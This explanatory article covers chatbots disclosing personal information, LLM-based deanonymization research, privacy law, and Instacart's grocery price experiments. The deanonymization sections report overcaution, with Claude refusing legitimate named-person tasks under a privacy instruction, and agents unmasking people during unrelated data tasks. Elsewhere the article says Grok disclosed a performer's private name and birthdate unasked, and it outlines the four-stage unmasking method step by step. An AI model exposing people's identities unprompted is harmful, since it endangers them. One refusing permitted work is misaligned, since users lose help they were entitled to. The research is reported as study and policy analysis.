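Futurism's screenshots show a data broker credited as the source of at least some of the home addresses. Brokers of this kind run people-search sites, and much of what they sell comes from government records. When someone buys a house, for example, the county keeps a public record of the sale so that later buyers and lenders can check who owns the property. A broker copies the record, links it to a named person along with other information about them, and offers the result online for a few dollars or less, usually without any serious check on the customer. A chatbot with web search can then read the broker's page. According to Harrison Dupré, Grok seemed good at comparing such pages with social media profiles and workplace websites, which saves the user from sorting through crowded and contradictory listings.

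Sherman objects to treating the first and last of these steps as equally public. To get a paper record, a person must know roughly where the target lives, go to the right building and perhaps wait. A person using a broker's site can search from anywhere in the country, often with just a name and an approximate age.

Violent people have used lookup services to find their victims for decades. In 1999 a New Hampshire man paid an online broker, Docusearch, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. He had been obsessed with her since school, and he drove to her workplace and killed her. Her mother sued, and in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) the state's supreme court held that a broker must take reasonable care before selling someone's personal information, because stalking is a foreseeable result. The court also held that a workplace address is not private if anyone can watch the person arrive, so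 finding it did not intrude on Boyer's seclusion. A broker in New Hampshire can therefore be liable for carelessness that leads to violence, but not merely for finding out where someone works. How the ruling would apply to a free chatbot with no information about its user's purpose is untested.

Legislators have restricted some of the brokers' sources in response to particular killings. In 1989 a fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. Congress responded in 1994 with the federal statute on drivers' records, which doesn't cover property or court records. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a gunman killed a federal judge's son at the family's home in 2020. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and sue those that refuse.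 It doesn't give the same right to ordinary members of the public, such as a woman hiding from a former husband. Brokers have challenged the law on free-speech grounds.

### Harm from disclosed details

Futurism's test exposed people but is not known to have led to an attack on them. Other incidents provide better evidence of injury. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, in February 2026 Grok reportedly published the legal name and birthdate of the adult performer Siri Dahl, though the user had not asked for them. Dahl had worked to keep both private, and said that impersonation accounts and stolen content under her legal name appeared afterwards. The entry relies on a single report, and someone else may already have known the name.

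Chatbots also hurt people by mixing up their details. A Spanish engineer was contacted by mistake at least eight times in three months because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his personal number as that of pharmacies and other businesses, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*. A software developer in Israel had a similar experience with Gemini. The mistaken contacts were only a nuisance, but the engineer could not easily stop them because he had no dealings with the pharmacies and could not see the answers the chatbots gave their customers.

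### How a language model unmasks an account

Unlike an address search, which starts with a known name, deanonymization links an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a real person. Computer scientists have known for years that this takes little information. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. But their method needed neat tables of ratings and dates. Most of what people write under a pseudonym is ordinary prose, and someone had to read it to make use of it.

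Large language models can do the reading. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe a method with four stages:

1. Extract. A model reads a person's posts and summarizes what they give away, such as a profession, a city, hobbies or a stray remark about a former school.
2. Search. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, much like a face template, and finds the closest candidates among thousands.
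3. Reason. A model reads the shortlist and picks the candidate most likely to be the same person, or none of them.
4. Calibrate. The system gives each proposed match a confidence score, and whoever runs it discards the matches below some threshold.

The researchers tried this method on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. At a threshold where 99% of the proposed matches were right, it found 45.1% of the people. A version of the Netflix method adapted to professional data found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since searching alone found only 4.4% at the same threshold.

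People who write more are easier to identify. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' comments on films into two sets, one from a general film forum and one from smaller forums, and tried to match each user's two sets using only the opinions about films. Allowing one wrong match in ten, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

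### Precision and recall

Lermen and colleagues also tested a simpler approach that dispenses with a fixed list of candidates. They gave an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, a description of an anonymous person and let it search the web. The targets were 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They removed names, links and account handles from the descriptions first. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. (That leaves one target unaccounted for.)

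The agent gave 251 names, of which 226 were right, so its precision, the proportion of its answers that were correct, was 90%. Its recall, the proportion of the people it could have found that it did find, was 226/338, or 67%. Precision matters to innocent people whom the agent might misidentify, and recall matters to people who are trying to stay hidden. As in face matching, a stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall.

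Each search cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers caution that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Somebody who links to their LinkedIn page on their profile is not trying to hide, and probably mentions their employer and city more freely than a whistleblower would. The researchers expect real recall to be lower, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, since a cautious system should not guess wrongly more often about strangers than about the test subjects. Even if they are right, precision could fall a long way. If the agent again named 25 out of 338 people wrongly, but the profiles were so much harder that it named only 25 correctly, half of its answers would be wrong.

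One of their tests used people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, partly redacted to protect their identities. The agent searched for 33 who had described their past research and proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine to be correct and rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted them. That is 82% precision, but they had no answer key, so the figure depends on their own checking. Another researcher, Li, had already identified six scientists from the same interviews by a different method. For at least some of the scientists, the redactions were inadequate protection.

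### When few people have a match

In the LinkedIn experiment, every person searched for had an account among the candidates. Real searches have no such guarantee. If an employer searches a forum for staff who complain about it, most of its staff will never have posted there, and each of them adds to the risk of a false accusation.

Suppose software searches for 1,000 people. When a person has an account on the forum, it finds the right one 60% of the time and picks a wrong one 5% of the time. When a person has no account there, it still picks one 5% of the time. The software is the same in every row of this table, and only the number of people with an account changes:

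| People with an account, out of 1,000 | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% |

Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. If $\pi$ is the proportion of people who have a match, $R$ the recall, $W$ the rate of wrong answers for people with a match, and $F$ the rate of answers for people without one, then

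$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

As $\pi$ shrinks, the last term in the denominator dominates. An attacker can respond by raising the threshold, which lowers $F$ but also $R$.

The researchers estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9% of those who did, and 90% of the names it gave would be right. This is the least convincing estimate in the paper, because that precision requires the software to wrongly name at most about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even with no errors in those 5,000 tries, the true error rate could be one in 1,700, and about 98% of the names would then be wrong. The researchers do say that the estimate becomes very variable when matches are rare.

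None of this helps someone whose pursuer has already narrowed the search. A manager who knows that one of twelve employees wrote a post starts with a high chance of a match.

### Agents that identify people unasked

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents sometimes unmask people while working on another task, even when no one intends it.

The researchers built pairs of small tables about invented people, one anonymous and the other identifying the people in it. Each table had ten records, and exactly one person appeared in both. They then gave an agent an innocent task, such as finding out whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. They counted a failure if, at any point, the agent worked out which anonymous record belonged to which identified customer.

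On the innocent task, Claude 4.5 identified the overlapping person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the kind of clue in the tables. GPT-5 did so in zero to five. When the researchers openly asked for the overlapping person, GPT-5 identified them in 16 to 18 of 20 cases, so its low rate on the innocent task was not due to a refusal to identify people.

On innocent tasks, an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate from 77% to 7%, with a small loss in quality. But when the user asked about a specific named person, the same instruction reduced Claude's success at the legitimate part of the task from 99% to 45%, because Claude refused too often.

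The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens at work. Ko and colleagues designed every task so that it needed both tables, and an analyst who combines two tables about customers will tend to notice a customer who is in both. They say they have not measured how common the problem is in practice. Their trials with real data were smaller. An agent with web access identified ten people from 40 search histories that AOL had released without names in 2006. The researchers had picked these histories because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent also identified one person from 30 conversations with ChatGPT, and that person belonged to a group of at most 12 people connected with the researchers.

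When a chatbot identifies someone without being asked to, the law is hard to apply because nobody intended the identification. An analyst who asks about spending and gets a name did not set out to unmask anyone, and the person named will probably never find out.

### Could people already do this?

The usual reply is that chatbots add nothing new, because search engines already find people-search sites and private investigators already unmask anonymous writers. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, points out that nearly every American household in the twentieth century received a book of its neighbours' phone numbers and addresses, and that people considered this normal.

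The reply is fairly strong for home addresses. Some people-search sites are free, and an abuser who knows a victim's name can find their address there in a few minutes. Sherman accepts that search engines lead to the same sites and mainly blames the brokers. A chatbot saves some time and clears up some confusion, which may matter to an impulsive person, but nobody has measured whether it leads to more stalking. The comparison with phone books is weaker. A phone book covered one area, so the reader had to know where to look, and a subscriber could ask to be left out. It also did not list anyone's children or previous addresses.

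The reply is much less persuasive for anonymous accounts. No phone book ever listed the names behind Reddit accounts. Lermen and colleagues concede that their models find nothing a skilled investigator would miss, but argue that the cost has fallen. If an investigator charges $50 an hour and needs three hours for each account, unmasking 1,000 accounts costs $150,000, and only a government or a large company would consider it. With the models, the same job costs $1 to $4 per account, or at most $4,000. Until recently, people who posted about an illness or a bad employer were mostly safe because they weren't worth an investigator's time.

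Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and that AI companies watch for misuse, but they doubt that the companies can prevent it. Unmasking an anonymous account can be split into summarizing, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask models to do every day for harmless reasons.

American law has long recognized that personal information is safer scattered than collected. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though each entry was public in some courthouse. The Court said people have an interest in the "practical obscurity" of such records. But the Court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, so the ruling limits what the government must release and puts no duty on data brokers or chatbot companies.

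### The exclusion for publicly available information

The state privacy laws that bind companies mostly exclude this information. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Comparison of US State Privacy Laws* (2025) covers 21 statutes, all of which excluded "publicly available information" from their definitions of personal data as of November 2025. In some statutes, that term covers information lawfully available from government records, and others add anything that a company reasonably believes someone has lawfully made available to the general public.

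In *The 'paradox' of publicly available data*, the lawyer Reynolds quotes Oregon's privacy law, which excludes data available through government records or "widely distributed media", and data the company reasonably understood the consumer to have made public. Reynolds concludes that companies can collect home addresses, criminal histories and social media profiles without restriction from such laws. A data broker may keep selling the record of a minor conviction after a court has erased it, because the record was public when the broker copied it.

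California's Delete Act, which lets residents send every registered broker a deletion request at once, has the same exclusion, according to Reynolds. A Californian can make a broker delete a shopping profile but perhaps not an address taken from a property record. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company sells reports for decisions about credit, jobs or housing, and people-search sites generally tell customers not to use their reports that way. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have brought many more brokers under the credit reporting law, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

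Legislators had good reasons for the exclusion. Without it, a newspaper archive or a register of doctors might need the consent of everyone in it. The Constitution also limits what they could restrict. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a broadcaster pay damages for naming a murdered rape victim, because the name came from court records open to the public. But most legislators were probably thinking of records that people consult one at a time, and the exclusion now also covers a system that compiles everything public about a person for anyone who types the name.

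### Inferences

Anonymous posts are also public, so these laws may not cover a company that collects them either. But if the company concludes that a particular woman wrote them, that conclusion is something she never published, so whether the law protects her depends on how her state treats inferences.

California has the broadest general rule on inferences. Its statute lists inferences used to build a consumer profile as personal information, and its attorney general said in 2022 that a business must disclose them on request. This applies even to inferences drawn from public information, according to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Oregon's definition of personal data includes "derived data", though the statute doesn't define the term. Colorado's rules cover inferences about sensitive matters such as religion and health, and a company must delete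 some of them within hours unless the person has consented. Washington's health privacy law covers health data that a company has inferred from information unrelated to health.

Most of the other states treat data as sensitive if it "reveals" something like a health condition, but do not define "reveals." In StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn*, Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that if a company can infer someone's religion from location data, then the location data reveals it and deserves the stricter protection. His reading is reasonable, but he is an advocate, and companies will prefer a reading in which data reveals only what it explicitly contains.

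None of these provisions fits unmasking very well. California's wording concerns profiles of a person's preferences and characteristics, and the statement "this account belongs to Jane Doe" might not count as one. According to the IAPP article, people can also ask to see or delete an inference only if they know which company made it. Someone unmasked by a company they have never dealt with is unlikely to know. Most of these laws don't apply to a private individual who runs the search at home.

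*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of privacy harm "compositional", meaning that every step that led to it was lawful and necessary, and that together the steps moved information out of the setting where the person had shared it, with real consequences for them. In the paper's example, a cancer survivor confides in a chatbot and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot remembers enough to mention regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software raises the risk rating.

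The route from a county office to a chatbot has the same structure. The law allows the county to publish the record, the broker to copy it, the chatbot to read the broker's page and the user to ask for it, so a regulator who examined any one of them would find nothing wrong. The concept describes the problem well but doesn't help decide which of the four should have to act differently. Chatbot companies are probably the easiest to regulate, because there are few of them and some of their chatbots already refuse these requests. Regulating brokers would prevent more harm, since it would also stop people who look up addresses without a chatbot.

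### Public data under the GDPR

The GDPR has no exclusion for public information. A chatbot company that serves people in the EU therefore needs a legal basis for giving out a resident's address, even if the address is already on a website, and the resident can object or ask for deletion. The Spanish engineer has a further argument, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. He can complain to Spain's data-protection authority, but an American in his position would have trouble finding a rule to cite.

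In 2014, Europe's highest court addressed the argument that the information was already public, in a case a Spanish man had brought against Google. It held that a search engine has duties separate from those of the websites it links to. The judges reasoned that a search on someone's name gives anyone a detailed profile that would otherwise be very hard to put together. That reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot that writes the profile out.

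Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable also depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including how much time and money those means would take. As unmasking takes less of both, more supposedly anonymous text becomes personal data without any change in the statute. A company that unmasked European accounts in bulk would often learn people's politics or health, and would have to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. It might argue that the posters had made this information public themselves, although people who use a pseudonym have taken care not to reveal that the opinions they publish are theirs.

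The GDPR's weak point is its exemption for purely personal or household activity. A man who looks up a former girlfriend's address on his own computer, and tells nobody, can argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to him. He loses that argument if he posts the address online. In a 2003 case about a Swedish church volunteer's web pages, the Court of Justice held that publishing personal details to everyone on the internet is not a household activity. The exemption also doesn't cover the company whose chatbot he used, because the GDPR expressly applies to those who provide the means for such activity. So Europeans have a claim against the company even where they have none against the user.

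### When the user breaks the law

In the United States, stalking law usually doesn't prohibit the search itself, as with smart glasses. The federal statute requires at least two acts with a common purpose. The stalker must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to watch the victim for one of those purposes. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause, or be likely to cause, substantial emotional distress. State laws differ in detail but mostly follow this pattern. The search becomes evidence of a crime if the user then sends a string of menacing messages or keeps waiting outside the house, though a single serious threat can also be a crime.

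Publishing someone's personal details, known as doxxing, is unlawful only in some cases. California makes it a crime to post someone's personal information online to frighten them and have others harass them. Illinois has let victims sue over some kinds of doxxing since 2024. Whether these laws apply depends on the publisher's purpose and sometimes on the consequences. A user who names the person behind an anonymous account out of curiosity may have broken neither law, even if that person loses their job as a result.

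The Netherlands intervenes earlier. Since January 2024 it has been a crime there to obtain or spread someone's identifying details in order to frighten them or seriously hinder them in their work, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. A Dutch user who gets a journalist's address from a chatbot in order to intimidate the journalist has committed the offence even before using the address. Prosecutors still have to prove the purpose, which will be difficult if the user has only searched.

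### What Grok does now

Looking up an American's address is usually legal, so the main thing that stops a chatbot from helping is its maker's policy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) says the company trains the model to "refuse requests with a clear intent to violate the law" without refusing too many sensitive questions. A name followed by the word "address" shows no such intent. A chatbot that followed this policy exactly could therefore answer most of Futurism's prompts, and would have the same gap in privacy protection as the law.

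Grok seems to have become more cautious, at least sometimes. In May 2026 Novak, a journalist, asked several chatbots for his own phone number. Grok refused, even when he repeatedly said it was a matter of life or death. ChatGPT, which had declined to give out addresses in December, gave him a former number and address of his, apparently from a ten-year-old document he had sent to a government agency. Asking for one reporter's phone number is a much weaker test than asking for 33 private people's addresses, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original test. xAI has also released a newer model since then, described in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, so it is uncertain how many of the 33 addresses Grok would give out today.

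## Instacart's price tests on grocery shoppers

In September 2025, two people using the grocery app Instacart could see different prices for the same eggs from the same store at the same time. Neither could tell, because shoppers don't see each other's screens. The loss to any one shopper was small, but Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024.

No general American law forbids a shop from doing this. Several states and cities have since banned surveillance pricing, which means using someone's personal data to set the price they are charged. Instacart says it assigned its prices at random. If so, many of the new bans might not have applied to its tests.

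### The simultaneous carts

Instacart takes online orders for chains such as Costco, Kroger and Safeway, and usually sends gig workers to collect the goods. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software tests prices on shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, investigated the tests with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. They published their findings on 9 December 2025.

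The investigators ran five tests at Safeway and Target stores in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Saint Paul and North Canton, Ohio. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time. In the fifth, they sat together in a conference room. Everyone took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing.

Of the items tested, 74% appeared at more than one price, and some appeared at five. When an item's price varied, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and 23% above it at most. Shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for each item. Saint Paul had seven such groups, and their totals for the same basket ranged from $81.24 to $86.78. A later check of only two products, with 88 volunteers, found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

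Accounts of the study differ on its size. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, gives 437 volunteers, while *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) gives about 200. The first figure counts everyone who sent in prices, and the second approximates the 193 submissions that the investigators analysed, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. They excluded the rest because volunteers had chosen the wrong size or store, or had left items out of their screenshots.

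That makes about 45 people in an average online test. The 8% of Seattle shoppers who got the lowest total were probably three or four people. The sample is easily large enough to prove that prices differed, but it can't show how often shoppers across the country saw each price.

### From a dozen eggs to $1,200 a year

At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen Lucerne eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The highest price was 80 cents, or 20%, above the lowest. A household that bought a dozen every week would spend $41.60 more a year at the highest price than at the lowest.

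If Instacart instead drew a new price for each household every week, with all five equally likely, the average price would be about $4.47. Each household would spend around $232 a year, and the two totals would usually differ by only a few dollars. How much the tests cost a family therefore depends on how long it stayed in the same price group, which nobody outside Instacart knows.

The investigators' best-known figure, $1,200 a year, ignores this problem. They took Instacart's own estimate of what four adults spend on groceries, $363 each per month, or $17,424 a year. They then multiplied it by 7%, the average variation in basket totals:

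$$\$17{,}424 \times 0.07 \approx \$1{,}220$$

The lowest and highest totals the investigators published for each store differ by 4.5% to 8.4%, so the 7% appears to be the gap between the shoppers charged the least and the most. To lose $1,200, a family would have to buy all its groceries through Instacart, from stores with price tests, and always be in the group charged the most. Even then, it would lose that much only compared with a family that was always in the group charged the least. The investigators call the figure a "cost swing" in one place, which is fair, and an extra cost in another, which is misleading.

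The investigators also can't tell what shoppers would have paid without the tests, because they did not compare the app's prices with those on the shelves. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. Instacart says that most customers see the standard price. If that was $4.89, the test only gave the other 38% a discount. If the standard price was lower, most shoppers paid more because of the test.

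The tests may also cost shoppers money later, because retailers can use what they learn from a test to raise prices for everyone. The study did not measure this effect. Instacart advertises that Eversight's software can raise a grocer's sales by 1–3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2–5%.

### Instacart's reply

Instacart told the investigators that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said that only ten retailers ran such tests, that the tests were short, and that retailers have long tested prices in their physical stores. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then admitted that it copied Target's public prices, added a markup, and had been testing how large the markup should be.

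Instacart said it was "always transparent about pricing", but it had told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

The investigators compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences, which is consistent with random assignment. With 193 people, they could have missed a modest effect, and Instacart may hold kinds of data they could not test.

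To show what Instacart's software can do, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative cites Instacart's own documents and an Eversight patent, granted in 2021, on testing prices in physical shops. It says Instacart's tools let retailers target offers based on how close people are to a competing store, how they shop offline, and even the weather, and that the company can use age, sex and household income in its experiments. This is a good reason to ask questions, but a patent doesn't show that Instacart used the invention on anyone. Instacart concedes that food brands may use behavioural data when they decide on discounts.

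On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings appeared, Instacart ended the tests. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* quotes the company's promise that families who buy the same items from the same store at the same time will "see the same prices — period". Retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. A shopper who gets an 80-cent coupon for the $4.79 eggs would therefore pay less than one who doesn't, even though both see the same price.

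### Why a shop may charge people different prices

American law generally lets a seller charge one customer more than another, as when car dealers haggle or cinemas give students discounts. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination, but it protects competing businesses, not households.

Discrimination law limits a shop's freedom to charge customers different prices only when the difference is based on a protected characteristic. A federal statute from 1866 bars grocers from charging Black customers more because they are Black. No general federal rule bars shops from charging men and women different prices, though some states have such a rule. In 1985, California's Supreme Court ruled that car washes could not hold "Ladies' Day" sales.

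A company can also disadvantage a protected group without using group membership to set prices. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that Asian Americans were nearly twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price for an online test-preparation course, because the company set prices by postcode. The 1866 statute requires proof of intent, so an unintended difference like this is hard to challenge.

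The shoppers who saw eggs at $4.79 had an even weaker claim because, as far as anyone knows, they had nothing in common except the price they saw.

### Groups that no statute names

Dog owners and people who scroll slowly have no protected characteristic either, but software may treat them differently. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls such people "algorithmic groups" and argues that discrimination law should cover them. Some have ordinary names, such as gamblers, single parents or "sad teens". Others, such as groups based on mouse movements, have no meaning that people would recognise. Wachter's examples include Dutch insurers that charged people more if their flat numbers contained certain letters.

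Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, concedes that these groups rarely fit existing law. Protected groups usually share a trait that people can't change or shouldn't have to, and often a history of oppression or a recognised social identity. People who discriminate in the traditional way also regard the group as inferior, whereas software can group people by how slowly they scroll without anyone thinking less of them. Claimants normally have to show that a comparable group did better, which is difficult if the groups change constantly and nobody outside the company can see them.

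So Wachter starts from the harm. On this view, discrimination law exists partly so that people can plan their lives and get jobs, loans and housing on terms they can influence. A hidden criterion obstructs them as much as one they were born with, because they can't do anything about it. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources:

- opacity, where people don't know which group they are in or what defines it
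- vagueness, where they know too little to act on
- instability, where the criteria keep changing
- involuntariness and invisibility, where a system measures things people can't control or don't notice, such as eye movements
- lack of a social concept, where no human idea corresponds to the group

The Instacart shoppers fit much of this description. They did not know their price group existed, could not leave it, and had no name for it. But random assignment involves no profiling. Wachter mentions that many scholars see no problem under discrimination law when private companies decide at random, and that some might even think it fairer, since a random decision ignores race and sex.

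Wachter's principle that decisions should depend only on things within a person's control is too broad, because it would rule out a coin toss as well as a secret score. Some schools allocate places by lottery precisely because parents can't influence the result. The stakes matter too. Paying 80 cents more for eggs does not stop anyone from planning their life, but being refused a loan or a government food subsidy might. The theory would fit better if Instacart had raised prices for people who lived far from a competing store. They would be paying more because of a circumstance they could not easily change, under a rule they did not know about. Current law would probably allow that too, and Wachter wants to close this gap.

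### The FTC's power over unfair practices

To stop an unfair practice under the FTC Act, the FTC must show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC doesn't need to show that a protected characteristic was involved.

The agency has long held that a small loss to many people can be substantial, so a few cents on millions of orders might count as substantial. Shoppers could hardly avoid a price difference they could not see, although they could have shopped in the store instead. The benefits are harder to weigh, because some customers probably paid less than they otherwise would have. Instacart also argues that the tests help retailers keep essential items affordable.

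Deception might be easier to prove. It requires a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decision. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., every shopper saw a bottle of Heinz ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper. Those original prices can't all have been the store's usual price. Groundwork Collaborative notes that FTC guidance treats a discount from a fictitious original price as deceptive. The varying original prices may be the part of the tests most likely to have broken the law.

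Reuters reported on 17 December 2025 that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing software. The agency would not confirm the investigation. The next day Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers, but that settlement concerned its claims about free delivery and its charges for subscriptions that people had not knowingly bought. When the FTC listed its recent pricing actions in August 2026, this was the only case against Instacart.

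That list appears in the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which also notes that Congress has not authorised the agency to ban personalised pricing outright. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, wrote in 2024 that consumers might find the practice unfair "even if this practice does not violate any existing law", in a statement quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The proposal concentrates on secrecy. Where shoppers expect everyone to see the same price, a company that personalises it should clearly tell them that it does, on what basis, and with what types of data. A company that didn't would probably be breaking the FTC Act.

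The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, and the comment period closed on 25 September (ArentFox Schiff, *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*). Even a final version would be guidance "with no independent legal force" (Truth on the Market, *Fine Print for Every Price*, 2026), so the agency would still have to prove in each case that the secrecy was unfair or deceptive.

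The FTC also lacks information. In January 2025 it published preliminary findings that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations and browsing histories. But one of its examples, a new parent shown more expensive baby thermometers first, was hypothetical (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). On 28 October 2026 the agency ordered Instacart, Target, Walmart, Uber and five other companies to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. The orders are part of a study and are not accusations of lawbreaking (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The companies have 45 days to answer.

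### Can personalised prices help poorer buyers?

Many economists think that charging people different prices can help those with less money. Suppose a product costs $1 to make, a student would pay up to $3 for it, and a lawyer would pay more. Whether personalised prices help the student depends on how much more:

| | Lawyer would pay up to $6 | Lawyer would pay up to $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable single price | $6: only the lawyer buys, profit $5 | $3: both buy, profit $4 |
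| Personalised prices | $3 and $6: both buy, profit $7 | $3 and $4: both buy, profit $5 |

In the first case, a ban on personalised prices would mean the student couldn't buy at all, because the seller earns more by ignoring poorer customers. In the second, the student pays $3 with or without a ban, but the lawyer pays a dollar more under personalised pricing, so only the seller gains from it. Critics of the FTC's proposal similarly fear that companies would withdraw discounts, according to Ars Technica's *Personalized pricing is “abhorrent,” but FTC limits may increase costs, critics say* (2026).

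In a 2023 study of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would lose. Those customers were businesses, so the result may not apply to families buying food. In its summary of the research, the FTC says that personalised pricing probably raises profits and that some consumers gain while others lose. It adds that consumers are less likely to benefit as the technology improves, although competition limits what sellers can charge.

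The argument also assumes that sellers will charge poorer people less. But sellers look for people who will accept a higher price, and some of those people are poor and have few alternatives. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the office supplier Staples tended to charge people more online if they lived far from a rival's store. Average incomes were higher in the areas with lower prices. New York City's council has cited a whistleblower at a ride-hailing company who said the company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, since they might not otherwise get home.

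None of this directly justifies random prices, because a random draw is as likely to give the discount to a lawyer as to a student. The seller benefits by learning how shoppers respond, and could use that information to lower some prices or raise others.

### Disclosure rules and bans

New York was the first state to require disclosure. Since November 2025, its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required most companies that personalise a price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative doubts that the notice helps much, because shoppers don't learn which data the company used or whether the price went up or down. In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart for information about its pricing and complained that customers could reach its disclosure page only through fine print.

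Other places have gone further by banning surveillance pricing. Maryland's ban, which covers grocery stores, took effect on 1 October 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New Jersey and Connecticut have also passed bans and that Seattle's became law in October.

New York City's council voted 44–5 on 12 November to ban pricing based on personal data. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that the ban covers shops as well as websites and allows fines of up to $1,000 per transaction. Genuine discounts remain legal, including loyalty programmes and reduced prices for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. Under the city's charter, the bill becomes law after 30 days unless he vetoes it.

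The state legislature passed its own ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. Smalley reports that advocates fear she may weaken the bill through amendments even if she signs it. In Congress, a bill by Representative Greg Casar would ban individualised prices that automated systems set using personal data, and would let individuals sue over violations.

The European Union has required disclosure for longer. Since 2022, online sellers there have had to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers also need a legal basis under the GDPR to use any personal data.

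### Would the bans cover random prices?

If Instacart's account is true, its tests fall outside the usual definition of surveillance pricing, since nothing about a shopper affected the price. The EU's disclosure duty probably wouldn't apply either. The FTC's definition of personalised pricing also depends on personal data. Sidley's *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2026) lists variations the agency does not count as personalised, such as prices that follow demand, regional differences and insurance premiums. Random prices are not on the list, but they too fall outside the definition.

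A regulator could argue that even a random test uses personal data. To show a shopper the same price each time she opens the app, Instacart has to link her price group to her account or device, and many privacy laws treat an account number as personal data. Instacart could answer that the number identifies the shopper but doesn't make her more likely to get a higher or lower price. That answer is untested, and its success would depend on whether the statute forbids only basing prices on personal data or forbids any use of such data in pricing.

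Enforcement is also difficult because random and personalised prices look the same to shoppers, who see only that someone else paid less. Even with 193 sets of screenshots and a survey, the investigators could not fully distinguish them. Any company accused of surveillance pricing could say that its prices were random, and officials would have to examine its software to check.

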